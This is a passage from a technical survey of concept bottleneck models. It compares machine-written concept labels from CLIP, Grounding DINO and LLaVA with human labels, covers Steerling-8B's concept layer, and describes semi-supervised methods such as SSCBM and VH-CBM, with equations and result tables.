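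Four systems, all of which still need task labels, cover most of the design choices. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) trains an extractor to reproduce CLIP's scores, which works for any image network. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) trains one on the yes-or-no outputs of an object detector. Post-hoc CBM and LaBo ("Language in a Bottle") train no extractor and compute their concept values from an existing network, usually CLIP.

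### From class names to a working model

The vocabulary usually comes from a language model. Oikarinen and colleagues asked GPT-3 three questions about each class: which features matter most for recognising it, what people usually see around it, and which broader categories it belongs to. They put two worked examples in each prompt, ran every prompt twice and pooled the answers. The question about surroundings can produce concepts such as "a branch", which may help to identify a bird without describing it. For CUB, they asked only about features.

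The pooled list is noisy, so they filter it in five steps:

1. Delete any concept longer than 30 characters.
2. Delete any concept that nearly repeats a class name, since calling something a cat because it is a cat explains nothing.
3. Delete near-duplicates.
4. Delete concepts with low CLIP scores even on the five training images that match them best.
5. After training, delete concepts that the extractor failed to learn.

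On ImageNet, the filters cut 9,087 candidate concepts to 4,380. When Oikarinen and colleagues switched off one filter at a time, accuracy stayed within 0.04 points of 71.89% in every case but one, in which they couldn't make the final layer sparse enough. Task accuracy alone therefore gives no reason to delete any concepts.

Debole and colleagues found that the filtered bird vocabularies of these systems still contained bad concepts, such as "loud, rasping voice", which no photograph can show, "a Mohs hardness of 10" and "a trackpad or mouse". *Concepts from Representations* (2026) adds that a language model usually writes its list without reference to the training images or the image encoder, so the encoder may be unable to distinguish some of the concepts. Its method uses a language model to score each candidate, giving high scores only to concepts that are visible, useful for telling classes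 apart and free of shortcuts such as the background.

CLIP then labels each image by giving it a score for every concept. Srivastava and colleagues instead use Grounding DINO, a detector that takes a text description and draws boxes around whatever matches it. They mark a concept as present if the detector draws at least one box with a confidence above 0.15, and they delete concepts it never finds. The detector searches each image only for the concepts listed for that image's class, as in Shi and colleagues' method.

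VLG-CBM trains its extractor on these yes-or-no labels with ordinary cross-entropy. Label-free CBM has only CLIP's scores to learn from, and it tries to reproduce their pattern. Let $q_j$ be the extractor's outputs for concept $j$ on all the training images, and $p_j$ CLIP's scores for the same images. After shifting and scaling both to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 (written $\bar q_j$ and $\bar p_j$), training maximises

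$$\text{sim}_j = \frac{\bar q_j^{\,3} \cdot \bar p_j^{\,3}}{\lVert \bar q_j^{\,3}\rVert\; \lVert \bar p_j^{\,3}\rVert}$$

where the cube applies to each entry separately. An image one standard deviation above the average enters as 1 and an image three above enters as 27, so the extractor has to agree with CLIP mainly on the images with extreme scores. The fifth filter deletes concepts whose similarity on held-out images is below 0.45. This checks agreement with CLIP, so a concept that CLIP itself gets wrong can pass.

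The last step fits the predictor. With $\hat c_i$ for the concept values of image $i$, Oikarinen and colleagues minimise

$$\sum_{i} L_Y\big(W\hat c_i + b,\; y_i\big) + \lambda\Big[\tfrac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert W\rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert W\rVert_1\Big]$$

The term $\lVert W\rVert_1$ sums the absolute values of the weights and pushes many of them to exactly zero. With $\alpha = 0.99$, this term makes up nearly all of the penalty. They choose $\lambda$ so that each class keeps 25 to 35 concepts.

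| System | Vocabulary | Concept values | Extractor | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM | a knowledge graph, or concepts with labelled examples | CLIP scores, or concept activation vectors | no training | sparse, with an optional extra part that uses no concepts |
| LaBo | a language model, then an optimisation step that shortens the list | CLIP scores | no training | dense, with normalised weights |
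| Label-free CBM | GPT-3, then five filters | CLIP scores | learns to imitate the scores | sparse, 25 to 35 concepts per class |
| VLG-CBM | a language model, then the detector | yes or no from Grounding DINO | learns the yes-or-no labels | sparse, about 5 concepts per class |

### What the method makes possible

The strongest argument for machine labels is that they make it practical to use far more concepts than people could label by hand. Oikarinen and colleagues built what they believe was the first CBM for ImageNet, with 4,505 concepts. Labelling the images by hand for that many concepts would take millions of hours, while their full training runs took at most 20 hours on a single graphics processor.

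The models also lose little accuracy. Places365, in the table below, is a collection of scenes such as kitchens and mountains.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary network | 88.8% | 70.1% | 76.7% | 48.6% | 76.1% |
| ordinary network, sparse final layer | 83.0% | 58.3% | 76.0% | 38.5% | 74.4% |
| Post-hoc CBM with CLIP | 84.5% | 56.0% | – | – | – |
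| Label-free CBM | 86.4% | 65.1% | 74.3% | 43.7% | 72.0% |

Label-free CBM beats the ordinary network with a sparse final layer on three of the five datasets. It doesn't use CUB's human concept labels, or even the names of CUB's concepts.

A readable final layer also lets people repair the model. For one picture of a strainer, the ImageNet model gave "a hat" a high value and predicted "poke bonnet", a kind of hat. Setting that value to zero changed the prediction to "strainer". The researchers also changed ten of the 4.5 million weights by hand, which corrected 38 predictions on the validation images and made 17 correct ones wrong.

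The method works best where CLIP does. For small specialised datasets that already have concept labels, such as medical ones, Oikarinen and colleagues consider it better to use those labels.

### Why meaningless concepts can raise accuracy

High task accuracy would be better evidence for the concepts if random ones didn't achieve it too. Srivastava and colleagues proved how fast random concepts catch up. Suppose a network passes on $d$ activations, and each of $k$ concepts is a random weighted sum of them. Take any linear classifier with weights $w$ that uses the activations directly. The best linear classifier built on the random concepts reproduces its output with an expected squared error of at most

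$$\lambda_{\max}\Big(1 - \frac{k}{d}\Big)\lVert w\rVert^2 \quad \text{if } k < d, \qquad 0 \quad \text{if } k \ge d$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the activations in any direction. The reason is that the predictor can reproduce any part of $w$ that lies in the space spanned by the concepts, and $k$ random directions capture on average a share $k/d$ of $w$'s squared length.

ResNet-18, the network often used for CUB, passes on 512 activations. With 112 random concepts, as many as in the usual human vocabulary, the bound is still 78% of its starting value. It is 59% with 211 concepts, the number Label-free CBM uses for CUB, and zero with the 723 of VLG-CBM. Real concepts often point in similar directions, so they span less of the activation space than random ones, but the bound still tends to fall as the list grows, because a longer list gives the predictor more ways to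 rebuild the activations, whatever the concepts mean.

Srivastava and colleagues therefore limit the average number of concepts with non-zero weights per class, which they call the *number of effective concepts*. With a limit of five, the systems separate more clearly:

| Concepts | CUB, CLIP features | CUB, features trained on the species | ImageNet, ResNet-50 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 25.4% | 68.9% | 41.5% |
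| Label-free CBM | 31.4% | 53.5% | 60.3% |
| LaBo | 42.0% | – | – |
| VLG-CBM | 60.4% | 75.8% | 73.2% |

The limit works well for CLIP features but much less well in the middle column, where random concepts beat Label-free CBM by 15 points. Features trained to name species presumably separate the species so well that a few random mixtures per class are enough to classify them. High accuracy with few concepts is therefore still weak evidence that the concepts are meaningful when the features were trained on the same task.

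The limit also helps short explanations reflect what determined the answer. Many explanations list only the five concepts that contribute most. When the researchers kept only the five largest weights per class on CUB, 49% of Label-free CBM's answers and 81% of LaBo's changed, compared with 0.12% for VLG-CBM, which had trained under the limit. A short list of concepts from Label-free CBM or LaBo therefore leaves out much of what determined the answer.

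Crowdworkers found VLG-CBM's explanations somewhat more reasonable than Label-free CBM's. On a scale where 3 means no preference and 5 a strong preference for VLG-CBM, the average rating was 3.33 over 200 images. Judging whether an explanation sounds reasonable is easier than judging whether each concept is in the picture.

### Comparing the labels with human ones

Debole and colleagues made the most direct comparison in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* They gave every system the same human-written vocabulary, so each machine label could be compared with a human one, and tested the labels of CLIP, Grounding DINO and LLaVA-Phi3, a small model that answers questions about images. The table shows precision, then recall.

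| Annotator | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

No annotator is reliable on all three datasets. The results are worst on the simplest pictures, the computer-drawn shapes. The models' training data surely included words like "red" and "cube", so Debole and colleagues suspect that the drawings are too unfamiliar.

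The set-up partly explains the good results on birds. Debole and colleagues explain that the LLaVA prompt, printed in an earlier version of the paper, names the image's class before asking about a concept. A model told that the image shows a cardinal can report a crest because it learned in training that cardinals have them. The class also helps Grounding DINO in the standard VLG-CBM procedure, where it searches only for concepts on the class's list. If that list contains the species' true attributes, the detector has little chance of reporting a wrong one. For Shapes3d, the class is only "red pill" or "not a red pill", which reveals little about the other concepts.

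Srivastava and colleagues measured a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.97 in their own check of Grounding DINO on CUB, so the detector reported many more false concepts than the table suggests. The two checks may have used different reference labels or averages. Someone with a new dataset should probably not count on 0.97.

CLIP had a different advantage, because Debole and colleagues used true labels from part of the test set to fit a cut-off for each concept that turned CLIP's scores into yes-or-no labels. A user without concept labels couldn't do this. *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports a similar weakness with a different measure. CLIP's concept accuracy was 24.4% on CUB's 312 attributes and 49.0% on AwA2's 85, while the models built on those scores classified 75.8% of the birds and 90.1% of the animals correctly.

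### What models learn from machine labels

Debole and colleagues then trained five models on each dataset, five times each. The models included a standard CBM with human labels and a CBM with LLaVA's labels. Lower scores are better for leakage and impurity (OIS).

| Dataset | Model | Task F1 | Concept AUC | Leakage | Disentanglement | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | human labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
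| | LLaVA labels | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| | LaBo | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| CelebA | human labels | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| | LLaVA labels | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| | LaBo | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
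| | VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| CUB | human labels | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| | LLaVA labels | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| | LaBo | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

A model trained on machine labels can perform its task very well with poor concepts. On CelebA, Label-free CBM predicts gender better than the model trained on human labels (0.99 against 0.95), but its concept score is lower (0.41 against 0.75). On CUB, the two models identify birds almost equally well, but Label-free CBM has a concept score of 0.25, against 0.91 for the human-labelled model. VLG-CBM on CUB is the only machine-labelled model that comes fairly close to the human-labelled one on concept quality, and its annotator also performed best.

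Debole and colleagues describe the concept scores as areas under the ROC curve and mention no rescaling, but many are below 0.5, the score for random guessing. On that scale, reversing a model's outputs would turn 0.17 into 0.83, and it's hard to believe that so many models learned their concepts backwards. The scores look more like areas under a precision-recall curve, where guessing scores roughly the frequency of the concept. On Shapes3d, 5 of the 42 concepts are true of each image, so guessing would score about 0.12. The paper doesn't confirm this reading. On either scale, the model with human labels scores far higher than the others.

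The leakage of 0.99 for the CBM with LLaVA's labels on CelebA may come from the prompt, which names the class. The class there is the person's gender, so the prompt gave LLaVA the task label before asking about lipstick or a moustache. The extractor then learned to reproduce any concept labels that LLaVA had guessed from gender. Naming the class may improve the labels for birds, but it also lets information about the task label into the concept labels.

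Low leakage on CUB is less reassuring than it looks because the true concepts already come close to identifying the species, which leaves little room for a positive score. All the CUB models except LaBo also started from a network trained to recognise the same 200 species. Debole and colleagues consider this difference the main reason LaBo did so badly.

The disentanglement results show specific cases of concepts being mixed. In the two systems built on CLIP, the output for "green object" on Shapes3d also responds to green floors, green walls and lime-coloured things. On CelebA, the "wearing lipstick" output of the CBM with LLaVA's labels also carries information about arched eyebrows, rosy cheeks and necklaces. A user who corrects "wearing lipstick" would be changing a value that also represents those other features.

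The comparison puts the systems at a disadvantage in some ways. Each normally uses its own vocabulary, but here they all had to use a human one. Debole and colleagues also switched off the filters that delete concepts Label-free CBM can't learn, to keep the vocabularies equal. The annotating models are small by current standards. The researchers expect that larger ones might label better but would need much more computing power. In later work, Debole and colleagues instead keep CLIP's embeddings and add a few human labels.

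### Faithfulness and the right part of the image

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* requires a faithful explanation to meet two conditions. The model must detect its concepts correctly, and the concept values must carry no information beyond their intended meaning (no "leakage"). According to the paper's summary of the field, most methods address only one condition at a time and usually lose some task accuracy in doing so. On Shapes3d, for example, VLG-CBM has very low leakage but does not detect the concepts correctly.

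Changing the architecture helps with only part of the problem. Tapli and colleagues insert a non-linear step so that the extractor and predictor no longer collapse into one linear classifier, but this step does not correct wrong labels from CLIP.

Labels would be better if they were based on the right part of the image. Grounding DINO's boxes give that location, but an extractor trained on whole photographs receives only the yes-or-no label. VLG-CBM occasionally crops a training image to one of the boxes and labels the crop with that box's concept alone. On CUB, cropping a fifth of the time raised task accuracy from 75.7% to 75.8%, and cropping every time lowered it to 72.3%. Task accuracy doesn't measure whether the extractor uses the beak to judge beak concepts. Covering the beak and checking whether those predictions change would test this. When labels are restricted to a class's concept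 list, the extractor could easily learn to rely on other parts of the image, as happened with species-level labels in Saralajew and colleagues' experiments.

Srivastava and colleagues also tested VLG-CBM on Waterbirds, a dataset of CUB birds pasted onto pictures of other places. It classified 69.83% of the images correctly, exactly as many as the ordinary network it was built on. Koh and colleagues got better results with changed backgrounds, but they trained the whole extractor on the concepts. VLG-CBM adds its concept layer to a network that is already trained, so any reliance on backgrounds that the network has learned remains.

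### Steerling-8B: labels for a trillion tokens

The largest use of machine-written concept labels is in text. Steerling-8B is an 8-billion-parameter language model that Guide Labs trained from scratch with a concept layer inside it. Unlike most language models, it learns by filling in masked words and produces text in blocks. Its training text needed concept labels, but no suitable collection existed.

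Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Atlas, the pipeline that produced the labels. Atlas first extracts hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents. Many tags are different wordings of one idea, as "contract law" and "law of contracts" would be, so Atlas then merges them into a standard list of over 33,000 concepts. Guide Labs trained an annotator to apply this list to any text, one chunk at a time. The annotator labelled over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages, code, mathematics and academic writing.

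People could not have done this. Even if every chunk were a thousand tokens long, a trillion tokens would make a billion chunks, and checking each for 33,000 concepts would take 33 trillion judgements. At two to three seconds per judgement, that is around ten million years of full-time work. But automated labelling can introduce errors at every stage, since a tag may be wrong, merging may combine two different ideas, and the annotator may misapply a sound concept.

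Guide Labs also had people judge the concept library, measuring how much they agreed and how coherent they found the concepts. Such a study can show that "contract law" makes sense as a concept, but a separate check is needed to show that the annotator attaches it to the right chunks.

### How the concepts enter the model

Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, explain the design. An ordinary language model turns each token into a list of numbers, the *hidden state* $h$, and computes the scores for possible output tokens from it. Here the hidden state first passes through two sets of concepts. The *known* concepts have labels from Atlas. The *unknown* ones, typically far more numerous, have none, and the model works them out during training. Each concept has an activation between 0 and 1 and a learned vector, and the model adds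 them up:

$$\bar h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j$$

Here $k_i$ and $K_i$ are the activation and vector of a known concept, and $u_j$ and $U_j$ are those of an unknown one. The output scores depend only on $\bar h$. The model trains jointly on four losses, the usual one for predicting text and three that shape the concepts.

**Concept presence.** A label covers a whole chunk and doesn't say which words express the concept. If $p_t$ is the model's probability for the concept at token $t$, the probability that it occurs somewhere in the chunk is

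$$P = 1 - \prod_t (1 - p_t)$$

and the loss compares $P$ with the chunk's label. Three tokens with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 give a $P$ of 0.93. But a hundred tokens with probabilities of only 0.02 each give 0.87, so the loss can be low without the model locating the concept. Ismail and colleagues also treat a missing label as "unknown" instead of "absent", which avoids some of the false zeros that troubled the image datasets.

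The independence loss penalises covariance between the known and unknown parts, so that the unknown concepts don't repeat the known ones. It removes only linear dependence, so the two parts can still carry information about each other.

**Reconstruction.** The unknown part learns to supply whatever the known concepts leave out, $h - \sum_i k_i^{\text{label}} K_i$, where $k_i^{\text{label}}$ is the concept's label.

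The output scores are weighted sums, so concept $i$ contributes $k_i\,(K_i \cdot w_y)$ to the score of token $y$, where $w_y$ are the output weights for that token. If "legal" has an activation of 0.8 and its $K_i \cdot w_y$ for "plaintiff" is 1.5, it adds 1.2 to the score for "plaintiff", and setting its activation to zero removes exactly that amount.

The concept layer makes up only 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and Guide Labs found that it reduced efficiency by a small, fixed amount across three orders of magnitude of computing power. Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

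### Do the named concepts drive the output?

Guide Labs objects that probes may find information the network never uses, so a concept can look interpretable and still have no influence on the model's output. It therefore built the explanation into Steerling-8B's computation. It requires that concepts take part in producing the output, that changing them has the predicted effect, and that such changes resemble what occurred in training. Concepts must also match descriptions people understand and account for enough of the prediction. To measure how much they account for, Guide Labs compares the concepts with a *residual*, the part that no concept explains. It reports that with larger training runs, more of the prediction goes through the concepts.

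This is a good answer for any single contribution, since the 1.2 points from "legal" really are part of the score. It leaves open how much the *named* concepts contribute. If the known activations match their labels and the reconstruction loss reaches zero, the two sums add up to

$$\bar h = \sum_i k_i^{\text{label}} K_i + \Big(h - \sum_i k_i^{\text{label}} K_i\Big) = h$$

which is the hidden state of a model without a bottleneck. Good text would then be possible with a badly chosen list of 33,000 concepts, because the unknown ones would make up the difference. A high share for concepts as a whole is therefore weaker evidence than a high share for the known ones.

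It is also unclear whether an active concept means what its name says. In the 2025 experiments, the model detected known concepts about equally well at every size, but detection improved with scale in the later, larger experiments. The description of the training data suggests that the reference labels in these tests come from Atlas. If so, the tests measure agreement with the annotator, including its mistakes. An independent check of precision, with people reading 100 chunks for each of 33,000 concepts, would take 3.3 million judgements, nearly as many as CUB's original labels.

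## Combining a few human labels with self-supervised features

Machine-written labels can cover every example but are often wrong. Several methods instead start with the few careful human labels available, which are more reliable, and use a network's internal features to extend them to the other examples. The assumption is that images with similar features usually share concepts. If a person labels one photograph "crest", that label is also evidence about similar unlabelled photographs.

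### Where the features come from

The features form an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a trained network computes for each image. DINO is a widely used network that learns its embedding without labels, by a method that *Using Deep Learning Models Pretrained by Self-Supervised Learning for Protein Localization* (2026) describes. Two networks with the same architecture, a student and a teacher, receive different views of one image. Each turns its view into $K$ probabilities, and the student learns to match the teacher by minimising

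$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} P_{\text{teacher}}(x)_i \,\log P_{\text{student}}(x')_i$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the two views. The teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student, and the $K$ outputs have no names. Some views cover most of the picture and others only a small part, so the student may have to match, from a wing alone, what the teacher computed from the whole bird.

*Maybe you don't need a U-Net* (2025) notes that a linear probe can classify images from the resulting features, and that the features of the next version, DINOv2, stay consistent when the pose or style changes.

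CLIP's embedding can also extend human labels, but CLIP is trained on captioned images, so it is not strictly self-supervised. With DINO, the human labels are the only link between the concept words and the images.

### Copying labels from similar images

The most direct way to extend a label is to copy it. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, do this in a model they call SSCBM. Every training image has a task label, but only a few have concept labels. SSCBM is a kind of concept embedding model. It mixes each concept's vector from one for "present" and one for "absent", according to the predicted probability. Training works like this:

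1. On images with human labels, compare the predicted concepts with the labels, using ordinary cross-entropy.
2. For every other image, find the labelled images with the most similar features and average their concept labels. Each weight is proportional to $1/d$, where the distance $d$ is one minus the cosine similarity.
3. Estimate the same concepts again from the image itself. Comparing a concept's vector with the features at each position gives a heatmap, and the concept counts as present if the heatmap's average exceeds a threshold.
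4. Penalise disagreement between the estimates from steps 2 and 3. This is the *alignment loss*.
5. Add the task loss for all images.

Suppose the two closest labelled birds are at distances of 0.1 and 0.3, and only the closer one has a crest. Their weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so the unlabelled bird gets a *pseudo-label* of 0.75 for "crest". The heatmap links the concept to a place in the image, which a copied label can't do.

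The table gives concept accuracy, then task accuracy, in percent. WBCatt contains white blood cells and 7-point contains skin lesions.

| Images with concept labels | CUB | AwA2 | WBCatt | 7-point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one per class | 89.0 / 66.7 | 85.1 / 89.0 | 91.5 / 99.1 | 66.6 / 66.8 |
| 5% | 90.0 / 67.4 | 95.4 / 89.4 | 93.5 / 99.6 | 71.0 / 68.8 |
| 10% | 90.9 / 67.7 | 96.5 / 89.8 | 94.0 / 99.7 | 73.7 / 70.1 |
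| 15% | 91.5 / 68.4 | 96.8 / 90.5 | 94.4 / 99.7 | 73.9 / 72.6 |
| 20% | 92.1 / 70.1 | 96.8 / 90.4 | 94.4 / 99.7 | 76.5 / 74.6 |
| all, ordinary CBM | 94.0 / 67.3 | 96.5 / 88.7 | 94.2 / 99.7 | 74.3 / 75.4 |
| all, concept embedding model | 96.4 / 79.8 | 95.9 / 87.0 | 95.3 / 99.7 | 77.2 / 75.9 |

With 10% of the labels, SSCBM seems to lose very little accuracy, but a model that always predicted "absent" would score about 80%. This is because about 20% of the labels are "present" when averaged over all 112 CUB concepts (a few common concepts raise the average).

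The neighbours' labels also make little difference to concept accuracy on CUB. When Hu and colleagues removed them and kept the heatmap estimate, concept accuracy changed by at most 1.2 points. When they instead removed the heatmap estimate and trained on the neighbours' labels alone, it fell to about 81% at every label fraction, hardly better than always answering "absent". The neighbours' labels mattered more for task accuracy when each species had only one labelled image (66.7% with them, 59.9% without), and for concept accuracy on the skin lesions. Hu and colleagues conclude that both parts are necessary, but the CUB results only partly support this.

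CUB and AwA2 are also odd tests of label scarcity, because their usual concept labels depend only on the class, which SSCBM has for every training image. Copying the concept labels from one image per class to the rest of that class would produce no errors. SSCBM copies less accurately because it uses nearest neighbours, which may belong to a different class. Blood cells and skin lesions are better tests because their labels describe individual images. On skin lesions, SSCBM with a tenth of the concept labels comes within a point of the concept accuracy of an ordinary CBM with all of them, but is five points behind on diagnosis.

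Copying labels also spreads any mistakes in them to other images. In an earlier abstract with the same title, *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, Bae, Shin and Lee propose a way to regulate wrong pseudo-labels during training.

### Correcting CLIP's scores

CLIP already has a score for every image and concept, so a user can spend the human labels on correcting those scores. *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* leaves CLIP unchanged and adds a learned correction:

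$$C(x) = \underbrace{E_I(x)\,E_T^{\top}}_{\text{CLIP's scores}} + \underbrace{\text{LN}\big(E_I^{*}(x)\big)\,W}_{\text{correction}}$$

Here $E_I(x)$ is CLIP's image embedding, $E_T$ holds its embeddings of the concept texts, $E_I^{*}(x)$ is the average of its features over the parts of the image, LN rescales that average, and $W$ is a matrix to be learned. Images with concept labels train $W$ directly. The others contribute through a *contrastive* loss, which for two images $i$ and $j$ of the same class is

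$$-\log \frac{e^{\,\text{sim}(C_i, C_j)/\tau}}{\sum_{m \neq i} e^{\,\text{sim}(C_i, C_m)/\tau}}$$

where sim is the cosine similarity, $\tau$ is a constant, and $m$ runs over the other images in the batch. The loss is small when an image's concept scores are more like those of its own class than those of other classes. A task loss trains the final classifier.

| Dataset | Labelled images per class | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy |
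|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, 312 concepts | 9 | 24.4% → 63.5% | 75.8% → 81.5% |
| RIVAL, 18 concepts | 8 | 58.9% → 77.5% | 95.6% → 98.5% |
| AwA2, 85 concepts | 10 | 49.0% → 81.1% | 90.1% → 93.2% |

These are big improvements in concept accuracy, but their size is hard to interpret. Most of CUB's 312 attributes are absent from any given bird, so a model that always predicted "absent" would have a plain accuracy far above 24%, and above 63.5%. Either the paper uses a different measure or the cut-off for CLIP's scores was badly placed. If the cut-off was the problem, some of the improvement may come from moving it.

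The contrastive loss also assumes that images of one class share their concepts and images of different classes don't. Male cardinals and summer tanagers are both red, yet the loss pushes their concept scores apart. It pulls a brown female cardinal's scores towards those of the red males. This helps the classifier separate species, but it can also leak information about the species into the concept scores.

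Nine photographs per species is 30% of CUB's training set. At 312 attributes per photograph, that takes 561,600 labels, more than a full set for the usual 112 attributes. The method needs far fewer labels on AwA2, where ten images for each of 50 animals take 42,500.

### A Gaussian process for each concept

In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole and colleagues use human labels without CLIP's text scores. Their model, VH-CBM, takes only the image embedding from CLIP or DINOv3. They fit a *Gaussian process* for each concept in this embedding space. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts a score for a new point from its distance to labelled points and estimates how uncertain that score is.

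The *kernel* determines how strongly two images influence each other. For embeddings $z$ and $z'$, it is

$$K(z, z') = \alpha^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z - z' \rVert^2}{2\rho^2}\right)$$

The *length scale* $\rho$ sets how far a label's influence reaches, and $\alpha$ sets how widely the scores vary. Training fits both. A short length scale suits a concept that changes between similar-looking images, and a long one suits a concept that whole regions of the embedding space share.

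The simplest case has one labelled bird $z_1$ with a score of 1 for "crest", an average score of 0 before any labels, $\alpha = 1$ and a noise variance of 0.01. Writing $\kappa$ for $K(z, z_1)$, the predicted mean and variance for a new bird $z$ are

$$\mu = \frac{\kappa}{1.01}, \qquad \sigma^2 = 1 - \frac{\kappa^2}{1.01}$$

A similar bird with $\kappa = 0.9$ gets a score of 0.89 with a variance of 0.20. A less similar bird with $\kappa = 0.3$ gets a score of 0.30 with a variance of 0.91, so the label barely affects its prediction. With more labels, the Gaussian process combines them in the same way and also accounts for how similar the labelled images are to one another.

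Many concepts have several values that exclude each other, such as wing colours. VH-CBM gives each value its own score, mixes the scores with a learned matrix $A$, and converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p(\text{value } j \mid z) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\text{softmax}(A^{\top} s(z))_j\big]$$

Strong evidence for red therefore lowers the probability of blue. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_s$ averages over the Gaussian process's distribution of scores, so the result depends on their variance as well as their mean. For a yes-or-no concept, a certain score of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.88, but a mean of 2 with a variance of 4 gives only about 0.78. Concept probabilities are therefore less extreme far from the labelled images, where the variance is higher. The variance also helps to decide what to label next.

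A linear layer then computes the answer from the concept scores. It trains on every image with a task label, after the Gaussian processes are fitted, so the task labels can't change the concepts. Fitting the concepts takes about 45 minutes on a single A100 GPU for CUB or CelebA and 2 minutes for the skin lesions.

### Results with 340 labelled images

Debole and colleagues began with 40 labelled images and added the equivalent of 60 more in each of five rounds, for a total of 340. The table shows the final macro F1 for concepts, on which always answering "absent" would score roughly 0.45.

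| Model | Image features | Human concept labels | Shapes3d | CelebA | Derma | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | ResNet-18 | all | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| CBM | ResNet-18 | 340 images | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| LaBo | CLIP | none | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Label-free CBM | ResNet-18 | none | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| VLG-CBM | CLIP | none | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
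| VH-CBM | CLIP | 340 images | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| VH-CBM | DINO | 340 images | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.89 |

The 340 images are 0.7% of the training set for Shapes3d, 1.4% for CelebA, 4.8% for the skin lesions and 7% for CUB. VH-CBM has better concepts than every machine-labelled model on all four datasets. On three of the datasets, the machine-labelled models are close to useless, so even a modest amount of human labelling makes a large difference.

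The comparison with ordinary CBMs is less clear. On CUB, VH-CBM with DINO scores 0.89 and a CBM trained on all the labels scores 0.86. But the CBM uses ResNet-18, an older and smaller network, so part of VH-CBM's lead may come from DINO's features.

A fairer comparison for VH-CBM is a linear probe on the same features with the same number of labelled images. With DINO features, the probe matches or slightly outperforms VH-CBM on CelebA and the skin lesions. VH-CBM does better in the other six combinations of dataset and features, but it also selected which labels to request, while the probe's images were random. When both used random labels, VH-CBM led in most combinations early on, but in only four of the eight by the last round. So most of the gain over machine labels comes from having some human labels and good features, and a probe is much simpler to build.

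The stronger argument for the Gaussian process is calibration (an error of 0 is perfect):

| Calibration error | Shapes3d | CelebA | Derma | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear probe, CLIP features | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| VH-CBM, CLIP features | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| CBM with all labels | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.32 |

An error of 0.23 makes a probability nearly useless for deciding which concepts to check by hand. The CBM's large errors may come partly from its training, which gives extra weight to under-represented values on imbalanced datasets and so tends to inflate the probabilities of rare concepts.

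A model can have good concept F1 and still separate the concepts poorly. On CelebA, VH-CBM's disentanglement is 0.40 with CLIP and 0.43 with DINO, compared with 0.75 for the CBM with all labels. On CUB, VH-CBM's disentanglement is 0.71 with DINO, close to the CBM's 0.75, but only 0.56 with CLIP, below VLG-CBM's 0.61.

The paper doesn't report leakage, which would be worth measuring. VH-CBM's task F1 on CUB is 0.88 with DINO, well above the 0.69 of the CBM with all labels, and its concept scores are continuous numbers computed from an embedding that separates species well. Training the concepts first doesn't rule out leakage, as the experiment with odd and even digits showed.

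LaBo's concept AUC on Shapes3d is 0.72 here but was 0.31 in the group's earlier comparison, although its task and disentanglement scores are the same in both. This supports the suspicion that the earlier AUC figures were areas under a precision-recall curve.

### Choosing which labels to request

*Active learning* uses the model to choose which labels to request from people. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to reasoning shortcuts, reports that requesting labels for the most uncertain concepts can remove shortcuts with fewer labels. This works only if the model's uncertainty indicates which concepts it may have wrong. If a model has swapped pedestrians and red lights with high confidence, this method would not select the label that exposes the swap.

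VH-CBM selects individual labels instead of whole images. The main text describes the final budget both as 340 annotated samples and as 340 annotated concepts, which are very different amounts of work. The appendix settles the matter with CelebA, which has 39 concepts per image:

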